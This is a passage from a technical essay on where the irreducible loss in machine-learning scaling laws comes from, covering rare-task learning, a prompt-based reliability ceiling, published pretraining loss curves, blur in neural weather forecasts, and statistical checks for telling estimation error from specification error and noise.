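When fresh text is unlimited rather than scarce, the term B/D^β disappears but A/N^α stays. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked what that remaining loss consists of.

They first argue from the shape of the curve that unlimited data cannot always make up for a network's small size. Suppose computing is proportional to N × D and a developer divides the budget optimally between network size and data. The two shrinking terms then satisfy αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so if α and β are equal, the extra loss above E is 2A/N^α. A smaller network of size n with unlimited data has an extra loss of A/n^α. The larger network therefore has the lower loss when (N/n)^α exceeds 2. For α = 0.34, the value that Kim and colleagues quote for Chinchilla, it must be about eight times as large. Huang and colleagues quote 0.46, which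 would lower this to about four and a half times. The argument assumes that the power law still holds with unlimited data, and they acknowledge that it might not.

To find the cause, they built a set of regression tasks that share one network. Each task has a list of features with different strengths and a frequency, which is the share of examples that belong to the task. They proved that the best network with N units keeps the N features with the largest utility, where a feature's utility is its strength multiplied by the frequency of its task.

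Suppose one task has 95% of the examples and another has 5%, and the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The table gives their utilities.

| Strength of the feature | Common task (95%) | Rare task (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 1/4 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| 1/9 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| 1/16 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| 1/25 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

A network with four units uses all four for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. More data from the same mixture cannot help, because the utilities stay the same. A fifth unit would go to the rare task, where its utility is 0.050, compared with 0.038 on the common task. A task that needs many features is at a similar disadvantage, because its strength is divided among them and each has a low utility.

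In their experiment with 32 tasks, the losses matched this prediction. Wider networks gained most on the rare tasks, and training for ten times as long did not help further.

Huang and colleagues also examined how training produces this outcome. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then presented it in one batch, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost it as training on the common tasks resumed. Wide networks kept more of it and built on it with the next batch. Once a network has enough units for the common tasks, those tasks leave little error to correct, so they cause only small changes in the weights and overwrite less of the rare task.

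When artificial tasks were added to the training text of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. The training updates for different tasks also interfered less with each other in the larger models.

The shortfall of a small model is therefore an estimation error, but adding parameters is not the only remedy. In the regression experiments, the networks could learn each task on its own. In the example above, increasing the rare task's share from 5% to 7% raises the utility of its main feature to 0.070 and lowers that of the common task's fourth feature to 0.058. The four-unit network would then learn the rare task's feature instead of the common task's fourth. A developer who cares about one rare skill can thus get some of the benefit of a larger network by changing the training mixture, which is part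 of the specification.

### A ceiling derived from the prompt

If the constant E were purely noise, no model could achieve a loss below it. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a law in which E is purely noise. In that law, E is the conditional entropy H(Y | X), which measures how uncertain the target output Y remains once the prompt X is known.

Majumdar also defines a reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt removes:

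R* = 1 − H(Y | X)/H(Y)

If four answers are equally likely and the prompt rules out two of them, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, so R* is 0.5. No model of any architecture or size can exceed R*. The proof uses a standard theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source.

More context can close part of the gap below 1. For example, a clearer prompt or a search tool can identify which of two databases the user means. Majumdar counts the rest of the gap as subjective, as in creative writing, where no further information can determine which text is right.

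These results depend on strong assumptions. The law includes the entropy and the errors from too few parameters and too little data, but it has no term for the error from a specification that excludes the truth. Its constant therefore equals the noise floor by assumption, so the law cannot be used to show that the fitted E of a real model is noise.

The ceiling also assumes that the prompt is the model's only source of information about the answer. Majumdar treats missing world knowledge as context the model doesn't receive, but a trained network stores many facts in its parameters. If it learned the answer to a question in training, a ceiling calculated from the prompt alone can be too low. The ceiling also depends on the choice of Y. If Y is the exact text of a program, it is unpredictable even when a correct program is possible, because many different programs can satisfy the same request.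 Majumdar therefore treats programs that pass the same tests as equivalent.

As evidence, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the best models have nearly equal scores. These scores are close to perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. That pattern agrees with the theory, but the best models may also stop at similar scores because their developers train them in similar ways, or because graders disagree about what good writing is.

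Majumdar's law also replaces the sum of the two shrinking terms with the larger of them. If the capacity term is 0.3 and the data term is 0.1, more data would bring no gain, while the Chinchilla law would still allow a gain of up to 0.1. Under Majumdar's law, a loss curve that has reached a plateau in one resource may therefore start to fall again as soon as the other increases.

### OpenAI's loss curve bends downwards

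For several years, companies kept their losses secret, so the public could not check such curves against the largest models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released a record of the company's pretraining losses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using the loss as a shared measure of progress that developers could base safety limits on.

The chart shows log-perplexity, which is the average log loss per token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase held out from training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), and OpenAI has since reached about 0.76.

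The decline was very uneven. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and says steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The factor depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

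No predictor can have an average loss below the noise floor, so any loss a model reaches is an upper limit on the floor for that text. If the measurements are comparable, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that at least 0.15 nats of GPT-4's loss were not noise. An analyst who had seen only the flat stretch could easily have placed the asymptote just below 0.9. At the earlier pace, the fall would have taken almost seven years.

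These losses may not be comparable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If a model's total loss on a file is 900 nats, its loss per token is 0.90 when the file has 1,000 tokens but 1.00 when a new tokenizer splits it into 900. An uncorrected change like this could hide progress after GPT-4, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was and exaggerating the acceleration. It could not easily explain the fall in 2026, long after the switch. The held-out set is also small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out.

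The Chinchilla law describes one training recipe at different sizes, so OpenAI's chart does not refute it even if the numbers are right. The chart's horizontal axis shows dates, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against compute. If the recipe stays fixed and resources multiply steadily, the law implies that improvement gradually slows, because each tenfold increase in resources removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. A sudden acceleration means that resources grew much faster than before, the recipe improved, or both.

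In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a fairly ordinary explanation for the flat stretch, attributing it to a delay at one company rather than to diminishing returns. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw does not claim this is certain, but thinks any other explanation should have to beat it.

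Anthropic's data give this explanation some support. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the work on the 2020 scaling law, published the company's losses on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). They also fall over time. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but that the change was less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before then while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

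Raw computing probably does not explain all of the progress, at least at Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that people overestimate how much computing the company uses. Training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each, and in many cases far fewer. Better data, architectures or training methods could account for much of the progress, though one upper limit on computing is not enough to determine their share.

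The models could still become more capable during the flat stretch, because pretraining loss does not measure what they gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards for solving problems. Techkoll reports that this stage brought large gains in capability at Anthropic with almost no change in loss. Conversely, METR's and Epoch AI's capability indices show no acceleration to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, which the loss does not capture.

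The published figures do not show which error shrank. A larger network or more text of the same kind would have reduced the estimation error. A training mixture with more code, which Raschka mentions as a possible source of such gains, could have reduced the specification error on a test made of code. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to use the 2026 recipe to train a model of GPT-4's size on the same amount of text as GPT-4, then measure how much of the 0.15 nats remained.

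## The record of weather forecasting models

Many neural networks for weather forecasting produce maps that look blurry, with weak storms and smeared details, even when their average errors are very low. This blurring is one effect of the specification.

Traditional forecasts come from programs that solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Networks trained on decades of past weather now forecast as well or better with much less computation, and weather services have begun to use them. By December 2024, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was issuing semi-operational forecasts from its own network, AIFS, four times a day, as Lang, Alexe and colleagues reported in *AIFS-CRPS* (2024). The US agency NOAA has deployed a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast experimentally, as Subich, Husain and colleagues reported in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven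 Weather Forecasting* (2025).

### Why the best single forecast is blurred

The first of these networks learned by minimising squared error. If y is the future value and m the forecast, the expected squared error is

E[(y − m)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − m)²

The forecast affects only the second term, which is zero when m is the average of the possible futures. That average is therefore the target predictor T.

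Suppose a storm of strength 1 will strike one of five neighbouring places, each equally likely. A forecast that puts the whole storm in one place is wrong four times out of five. Each miss adds a squared error of 1 where the storm strikes and another 1 where it was forecast, which meteorologists call the double penalty. The expected total squared error is 1.6, compared with 1.0 for forecasting no storm and 0.8 for forecasting the average of the five outcomes, a strength of 0.2 in every place.

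At longer lead times, the storm might strike any of 20 places with equal probability. The average forecast is then 0.05 at each place, which no longer looks like a storm, but its total squared error is 0.95, half the expected error of a forecast that picks one place.

Subich and colleagues give a more general formula. If the real weather varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast has standard deviation s and correlation ρ with it, the expected squared error is

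1 + s² − 2sρ

This is smallest when s = ρ, so a forecast with a correlation of 0.6 should show only 60% of the real variation. Small features are generally harder to predict than large ones, especially at longer range, so they fade first and the map blurs.

A better network can remove some of this blur. Subich and colleagues followed features about 400 km across while a coarse version of GraphCast was training. The network quickly smoothed them, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. Blur that disappears as the network learns was an estimation error. The rest is part of T, because the available information does not determine where the small features will be. This remaining blur is ideal under squared error, just as a constant forecast of zero was in the two-peak example. It is a specification error when people need a realistic storm or the probability of one.

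Blurring a forecast can lower its squared error without adding information. *A Machine Learning Outlook* (2023) shows this with a physics-based forecast of Storm Darcy, which hit northern Europe in February 2021. A deliberately blurred version of the forecast had a lower error than the original.

### How much of GraphCast's success is blur

GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, then repeats this on its own output to forecast up to ten days ahead. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GraphCast*, 2022) trained it on 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They compared it with HRES, ECMWF's leading single physics-based forecast, on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast range. GraphCast had the lower root-mean-square error (RMSE) on 90.3% of them.

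To check whether blur explained GraphCast's advantage, its developers fitted the best possible blurring filter to each system. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0% of the combinations, although the gap generally narrowed, so its advantage came mostly from better predictions.

GraphCast predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than HRES at ranges from 18 hours to almost five days, but Subich and colleagues found that it made cyclones too weak, increasingly so at longer ranges. Both findings can hold because wind patterns thousands of kilometres across steer a cyclone, while its strength depends on much smaller features. GraphCast was also better than HRES at identifying extreme heat five and ten days ahead, but not 12 hours ahead.

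### Scoring a range of futures

An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, that represent different possible futures. The usual score for one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and lower values are better:

CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

Here y is the outcome, and x and x′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term penalises distance from the outcome. The second rewards spread, because otherwise the members would all collapse onto one value.

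Suppose the wind will be either 10 or 30 metres per second, with equal chance. If a forecast gives each value a probability of one half, draws from it differ from the outcome by 10 on average, whichever value occurs. Two draws also differ from each other by 10 on average. The CRPS subtracts half of the second average from the first, which gives 10 − 5 = 5. A single forecast of 20 has no spread, so its CRPS is its full distance from the outcome, which is 10. Both forecasts have a mean of 20, so the squared error of the mean is the same for both.

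Developers often train with only two members at a time. The average of |x − x′| then understates the spread because it includes each member's distance from itself, which is zero. A "fair" version of the score leaves out these self-comparisons, but with two members it gives a perfect score of zero whenever one member matches the outcome, however wrong the other is. If the outcome is 30 and one member is 30, the score is zero whether the other is 10 or 1,000. Lang and colleagues therefore trained their network on a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS.

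### Networks that produce many futures

The main systems differ in much more than their loss, so comparing their scores does not isolate its effect.

| System | Training task | Parameters | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Minimise squared error | 37 million | 6 hours |
| GenCast | Remove noise from weather maps | 57 million | 12 hours |
| AIFS-CRPS | Minimise the mixed CRPS | 229 million | 6 hours |
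| FGN | Minimise the fair CRPS | Four networks of 180 million | 6 hours |

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) introduced a diffusion model of the same name. The model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a weather map, so different noise leads to a different future. It kept GraphCast's source of training data and quarter-degree grid spacing, but changed the training task, the main part of the network, the size and the time step. Its training also uses squared error, but to measure how well the network removes noise. The blur in some forecasts therefore comes from using squared error to train a network that gives only one answer, not from squared error alone.

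GenCast had a significantly lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and forecast range. The RMSE of its ensemble mean was as good or better in 96%. Price and colleagues also built an ensemble from GraphCast by slightly changing the starting conditions. That ensemble was overconfident and had a better CRPS than ECMWF's in only 27% of cases.

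Forecasts of extreme events can be compared by how much they help someone who must decide whether to prepare. In one example, the danger is a temperature above the 99.99th percentile the next day, and preparing costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent. In that case, GenCast's forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much as those of ECMWF's ensemble.

The most direct evidence about blur comes from GenCast's and GraphCast's forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in 2019. Each forecast in GenCast's ensemble was sharp, but the average of 50 of them was blurred and resembled GraphCast's forecast. At a range of 15 days, the average and GraphCast's forecast were both blurrier. GraphCast's blur is therefore roughly what we would expect from a network that averages the possible futures correctly.

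Averaging also distorts quantities calculated from the forecast. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the east or from the west, the average wind is zero, although neither outcome is calm. Price and colleagues found that GraphCast strongly underestimated wind speed for a similar reason, while GenCast had almost no such bias.

ECMWF's two networks allow a closer comparison because AIFS-CRPS largely follows the design of AIFS, though it receives random noise and is trained on CRPS instead of squared error. As forecasts reached further ahead, AIFS progressively lost small-scale energy, a measure of how strongly the weather varies over short distances, while the members of AIFS-CRPS kept theirs. The different training loss may not be the only reason, because Lang and colleagues also removed fine detail from the previous map before adding the predicted change. They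 did this because an early version of AIFS-CRPS had built up too much fine detail in some variables.

AIFS-CRPS improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by about 5–20% for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, on both CRPS and the error of the ensemble mean. It was sometimes worse in the stratosphere, and its members were too spread out for some variables. Lang and colleagues consider the detail its forecasts preserve important for extreme weather such as tropical cyclones.

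Google DeepMind's later functional generative network, FGN, needs only one pass through the network per time step, whereas GenCast refines each map repeatedly. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) found that FGN's CRPS was 6.5% lower than GenCast's on average, and the RMSE of its ensemble mean was 5.8% lower. In decisions about extreme weather, FGN matched GenCast on temperature and did better on wind. Its cyclone tracks three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead.

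A single FGN network with GenCast's capacity and time step, trained only to predict one step ahead, had a 2.7% lower CRPS than GenCast. Training it on longer forecasts raised the advantage to 4%. The rest of the full FGN model's 6.5% advantage came from the combination of larger networks, the use of four of them and a shorter time step. GenCast already avoided the averaging problem by producing a distribution, but more capacity may still have reduced the estimation error.

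FGN's training loss scores each place separately, so separate forecasts for each town could score well without fitting together. But in FGN, the same 32 random numbers control the variation in all 87 million values of a weather map. Alet and colleagues think this encourages the network to produce coherent weather systems. They also suspect that the restriction to 32 numbers is slightly too tight, which might explain faint honeycomb patterns in some forecasts.

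### Sharp forecasts without an ensemble

A network can also produce sharp forecasts without representing a distribution. Subich and colleagues showed this by changing GraphCast's loss and leaving its architecture alone. They split each map into patterns of different sizes. For patterns of one size, let a be the amplitude in the forecast, b the real amplitude and ρ the correlation between them. The squared error is then

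(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − ρ)

A network can shrink the second term by reducing the amplitude a, which is why it blurs what it cannot predict. The modified loss replaces ab with the square of the larger amplitude, so reducing a below b no longer shrinks the term.

For example, let b be 1 and ρ be 0.6. Ordinary squared error is 0.80 for a forecast with full amplitude and 0.64 for a blurred forecast with an amplitude of 0.6, so it favours the blurred one. Under the modified loss, the full-amplitude forecast still scores 0.80, but the blurred one scores 0.96.

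They continued training an existing version of GraphCast with this loss for about 26 GPU-days, compared with roughly a GPU-year to train similar networks from scratch. Its effective resolution, the smallest scale at which its maps have realistic variation, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The two figures use different criteria. The original network had lost more than a quarter of the real energy at scales below 1,250 km, whereas the new one had too much energy below 160 km. Cyclones regained realistic strength, and their positions were forecast as well as before.

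This is strong evidence that the loss caused much of GraphCast's blur, since the size and architecture stayed the same. A single forecast from the modified network is still not probabilistic. Its sharp map shows one plausible storm, perhaps in the wrong place, with no estimate of how likely that storm is. But when Subich and colleagues combined nine forecasts started at different times, the modified network had a better CRPS than the original, with little change in the error of the mean.

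### Enlarging a squared-error model

Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, directly measured how the small-scale energy in forecasts changes as a model trained to minimize squared error grows. They trained networks with 0.7 million to 457 million parameters and compared the ones closest to the best size for each computing budget. With larger budgets, the forecasts became sharper and their small-scale energy came closer to that of real weather, but the improvement was gradual and showed signs of levelling off. Larger budgets also meant more training, so the result does not isolate the effect of size.

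They then used the modified loss for only the last 5% of training. This brought the energy of one-day forecasts closer to that of real weather at every network size they tested. In a network of 115 million parameters, the match was almost exact, and the RMSE hardly changed. This short change of loss sharpened the forecasts more than a large increase in computing did. When they instead used the last 5% to train on forecasts several steps long, the error at longer range fell but the forecasts became blurrier.

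The squared error kept falling as the computing budget grew, by about 39% for every tenfold increase. It fell faster for pressure than for moisture, which has finer structure, though Subramanian and colleagues did not establish why. In their fits, the best use of ten times as much computing was a network 3.8 times as large, trained on 2.7 times as many examples, counting repeats. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several existing designs at smaller budgets and concluded that more training data helped more than a larger network.

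Data also seems to have limited the largest networks of Subramanian and colleagues. Neither their network with 385 million parameters nor their network with 1.24 billion reached the loss extrapolated from smaller runs. The networks had trained on the same historical weather about 6 and 14 times. Their loss on the training data came close to the extrapolated value, but their loss on unseen weather stopped falling at about 0.005. Stronger regularisation narrowed the gap between the two losses for the larger network, but its loss on unseen weather levelled off slightly higher, near 0.006. This plateau probably came from overfitting, which is an estimation error, whereas the blur came largely from the choice of loss.

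## How to tell which error remains

Subramanian and colleagues distinguished overfitting from blur by comparing losses on old and new weather and trying a second loss function. A plot of loss against network size would not have separated the two. Several other tests can help find the cause of a plateau, but each can also lead to the wrong conclusion.

### Estimating where the curve ends

A size sweep needs at least three networks whose sizes grow in a constant ratio, such as 1, 10 and 100 million parameters, trained on the same data. If the loss follows E + A/N^α, each step in size multiplies the excess above E by the same factor q. Each drop in loss is then q times the previous one, so q is (L2 − L3)/(L1 − L2). Subtracting all the drops still to come from the last loss gives the asymptote:

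E = L3 − (L2 − L3)² / ((L1 − L2) − (L2 − L3))

If the losses are 2.80, 2.40 and 2.20, the drops are 0.40 and 0.20, so q is one half. The remaining drops are 0.10, 0.05 and so on. These add up to 0.20, so the asymptote is 2.00.

If the last loss is 2.21 instead, the estimate moves to 2.04, so an error of 0.01 grows about fourfold. In general, a small error in the last loss is multiplied by 1/(1 − q)². If α is 0.34, as in the Chinchilla law, this factor is about 23 when each network is twice as large as the one before, but only 3.4 when each is ten times as large. Widely spaced sizes therefore give a much more reliable estimate.

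Errors in the other losses matter too. With three losses and an unknown floor, an error in the middle loss matters as much as one in the last. For example, a middle loss of 2.41 instead of 2.40 lowers the estimate to 1.955. The middle matters less when analysts fit a simple power law with no unknown floor. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that in that case, errors at the ends of the size range matter most, and extrapolation does not amplify an error in the middle.

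Fits to many more networks have a similar weakness. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), raising the assumed floor, E, from 1.55 to 1.85 mainly changed the exponent for network size and left the other constants almost the same. *Skaling* (2026) avoids the problem by fitting differences between losses, from which E cancels. This cut the error in predicting much larger runs from 2.46% to 0.79% on one collection of training runs, and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another. Developers can therefore predict their next model's performance without estimating E, but this method does not help them find out what E consists of.

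*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends repeating runs with different random seeds and checking the curve on sizes left out of the fit. These checks matter because the formula assumes a steady power law. In one run, Feder and Urbanke's transformers with two, four and eight layers had regrets of 0.128, 0.107 and 0.040 bits. From these values, the formula gives an asymptote of 0.138 bits, higher than all three, because the second drop was larger than the first.

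Even an asymptote known exactly combines noise and specification error, as the term E does in a language model's scaling law. If the sweep uses a fixed set of data, the asymptote also includes the loss from having too few examples. Repeating the sweep with more data can reveal this shortage, because the asymptote should then fall, but it doesn't separate noise from specification error.

### Testing a network on its own assumptions

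In a self-simulation, the experimenter generates data from the specification, then trains and tests the network on those data. The specification's assumptions are correct for these data by construction, so any loss above that of T is an estimation error. If the network does well on the simulated data but badly on real data, the specification is the most likely cause.

Telling which error remains is easiest when the specification includes a simulator or a full Bayesian model. A language model developer could sample text from a trained model and train a second network of the same design on that text. The developer can calculate the first model's probabilities, and so the noise floor of the generated text.

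Failure on real data can still be partly an estimation error, because a network's output can be arbitrary on data unlike any in its training, as the experiments with wrong simulators showed. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) lists three kinds of mismatch: the simulator cannot reproduce the real mechanism, the prior gives little weight to the right settings, or the observations lie outside the range of the simulations. For example, a flood simulator tuned to past storms may produce too few extreme winds. Comparing real and simulated inputs can show whether the real data differ from what the network was trained on.

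A model can have the same average loss on its own samples as on real outcomes and still have the wrong specification, so the experimenter has to compare more than the average loss. In the two-peak example, the best single Gaussian has a loss of 1.42 nats on both, even though a better specification could lower the loss on the real outcomes by 1.61 nats. The two losses are equal because the Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the real outcomes.

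### Calibration and predictive checks

For networks that estimate a posterior, simulation-based calibration is a more precise form of self-simulation. In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) draw a setting θ from the prior, simulate data with it and use the method under test to produce, say, 99 samples from the posterior. They then count how many samples lie below the true θ.

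If the posterior is exact, the true θ and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution given the data, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely and the histogram of counts over many simulations should be flat. A hump in the middle means the computed posteriors are too wide on average, a U shape means they are too narrow, and a slope means they are biased.

This check examines only the estimation error, because all its data come from the specification. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) stress in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that it cannot reveal a mismatch between the model's assumptions and the process behind real data. It can also miss large estimation errors. A network that returns the prior whatever the data passes the usual version of the check, because the true θ is also a draw from the prior. Modrák and colleagues detect this failure by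 ranking a quantity that depends on the data as well as θ, such as the probability of the data given θ.

The overall histogram may also look flat when the estimates are too high for some settings and too low for others, because the errors cancel. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates the check on settings that are plausible given the observed data. The method draws settings from the posterior for the real data, simulates new data with each, and tests the posterior computed from the real and new data together. For a trained network, this takes very little extra computing.

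A posterior predictive check compares real data with data generated by the fitted model, so it can reveal wrong assumptions. The analyst chooses a statistic and looks at whether its real value would be unusual in the generated data. Whether the check finds an error depends heavily on the statistic chosen. In the two-peak example, checking the mean and variance reveals no problem, but checking the share of outcomes between −0.5 and 0.5 does, because the single Gaussian predicts 38% and the real share is almost zero.

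The standard check tests a model on the same data used to fit it, which makes the model look better than it is. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) explains that this check therefore tends to miss misspecification. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) tests the model on held-out data instead, but this leaves less data for fitting.

Another check is to predict each observation from all the others and record the probability that the forecast gave to values lower than the one observed. For a well-calibrated model, these probabilities spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. In the two-peak example, they would cluster around 0.16 and 0.84. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, prove that the probabilities are not independent, since each observation helps to predict the others. Tests that assume independence therefore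 miss some faults, and Tesso and Vehtari propose tests that do not assume it.

Sometimes a predictive check can show which assumption is wrong. In *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, Dutta and Moran (2026) fitted a linear model with hidden variables to simulated data. The model assumed that the hidden variables formed one Gaussian cloud, but they formed two clusters. Data generated from the assumed cloud failed a check against held-out data, but data generated from hidden values inferred from observed examples passed, so the error was in the assumed cloud and not in the rest of the model.

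A predictive check tests Q, so either error can make it fail. A failure points to the specification only if a self-simulation or a calibration check has already shown that Q is close to T. Passing does not rule out a specification error, because a forecast can be well calibrated and still leave out useful information. For example, a two-peaked forecast for the bus is correct on average over all mornings, but using the train timetable would improve it every morning.

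### Changing one thing at a time

Experimenters can also change one part of the training and see whether the loss on new data falls.

| Change | Outcome | Likely cause of the plateau | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | Loss falls | Too few parameters | Size can also change the inductive bias |
| Larger network | Training loss falls, loss on new data rises | Too little data or regularisation | The smaller network's errors may have offset a mistake in T |
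| More examples | Loss falls | Too little data | The new examples may come from a more suitable mixture |
| Longer training | Loss falls | Training stopped too early | A flat stretch can come before a late drop |
| Averaging retrained networks | Loss falls | Variation between runs | Errors that all the runs share remain |
| New output distribution, same size | Loss falls | Wrong output distribution | The new output may also be easier to train |
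| New input | Loss falls | Missing information | Some analysts would have called this loss noise |
| Any of these | Loss stays the same | Noise, or an assumption that nobody has changed | Two limits may have to move together |

The table is only a guide, because the causes interact. In the TabICL experiments, the new prior helped only with the new architecture, so someone who changed only the prior would have judged it useless. The experimenter also has to retune the training settings after each change, as Kim and colleagues did with the weight decay.

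### What disagreement between networks misses

Retraining a network from different random starts shows how much its predictions depend on chance. Researchers often use the disagreement among these networks, called an ensemble, to measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. But if ten networks can each output only one bell curve for the bus, all ten will centre it near five past eight, so they will agree almost perfectly and share the same large error.

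Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain that the usual measures count this shared error as noise. A network that outputs a mean and a variance learns the variance from its prediction errors, which include its bias. If the real noise has a variance of 0.01 and the predicted mean is off by 0.5, the best variance to output is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. The ensemble then indicates a lot of noise and little epistemic uncertainty, when the opposite is true.

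*JUCAL* (2026) argues that the inconsistency disappears when the models are flexible enough, but Jiménez and colleagues found it in neural networks as well. Their test curve oscillated rapidly in a region with almost no noise, and regularisation had kept the networks from learning the oscillations. The ensemble overestimated the noise there, and its members' predictions differed little.

Disagreement between the networks in an ordinary ensemble also misses part of the estimation error, because they all learn from the same examples. To measure the missing part, Jiménez and colleagues trained ten networks on each of 20 simulated data sets. An ordinary ensemble captured the variation between training runs but not the variation between data sets. They recommend treating estimates from ordinary ensembles as lower bounds and assessing bias separately, for example on held-out data.

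Better training can make disagreement between networks less informative. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) built a task with two locations. At the first, labels are fair coin tosses. At the second, a hidden bit sets the chance of a 1 to either 10% or 90%. The networks see examples only from the first location but must predict a label at the second. Without knowing the hidden bit, the best forecast is 50%. Knowing it would reduce the expected loss by 0.368 nats.

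As eight small networks trained, their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats, because they all learned to predict 50%. A few examples from the second location would reveal the hidden bit, which no number of examples from the first could do. Young's theorem also covers prior-data fitted networks, so two well-trained copies can agree closely even when their data doesn't determine the answer.

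Disagreement can also be too large. Young shows that in a linear model with more parameters than examples, disagreement depends on the size of the random starting weights. Doubling these weights quadruples the variance between the predictions, even with the same data.

Disagreement among networks seems to predict error best close to the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tests networks that predict the consequences of actions. Disagreement among five such networks had a correlation of 0.678 with the actual error when the actions were similar to those a policy for the task would choose, but only 0.027 when the actions were random.

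A few real outcomes can expose an error that an ensemble shares. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines models that simulate people's answers to questions in different countries. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of this shared part was the same in every country. Estimating each question's bias from real answers in seven countries and subtracting it cut the average error in other countries from 0.194 to 0.129. Disagreement among the models predicted errors in differences better than errors in levels, probably because subtracting one level from another cancels a constant shared error.

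### Estimating the noise floor

An estimate of the noise floor would show how much of the error at an asymptote a better model could remove. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) describes this as separating a model's deficiencies from the difficulty of the task. The most direct method needs several outcomes for the same input. These are rarely available for text, since most long passages occur only once, but several people can label the same photograph.

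If 45 of 50 people label a photograph as a cat and five as a dog, even the best classifier will disagree with a randomly chosen labeller about 10% of the time. Averaging the minority's share over all photographs estimates the lowest possible error rate. With few labels per photograph, this estimate is too low on average. For a photograph that divides people evenly, three labels are unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the minority's average share is 25% rather than the true 50%.

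Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama prove in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) that this bias shrinks quickly when most cases are clear. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 labels per photograph, the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points. Even so, the estimated floor was higher than the 0.05% error rate of an existing vision transformer, which is impossible for a true floor. The people who supplied the repeated labels had seen only shrunken photographs, while the original labels effectively came from the full-size versions, so the estimate was for a harder task.

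Using a model's probabilities in place of people's labels does not solve the problem, even if the probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose half the photographs show cats, half show dogs, and anyone can tell them apart. A model that gives every photograph a 50% chance of being a cat is perfectly calibrated, but estimating the floor from its probabilities would give 50% instead of zero. Ushio and colleagues show that a method called isotonic calibration can recover the right floor if the original probabilities rank the photographs correctly.

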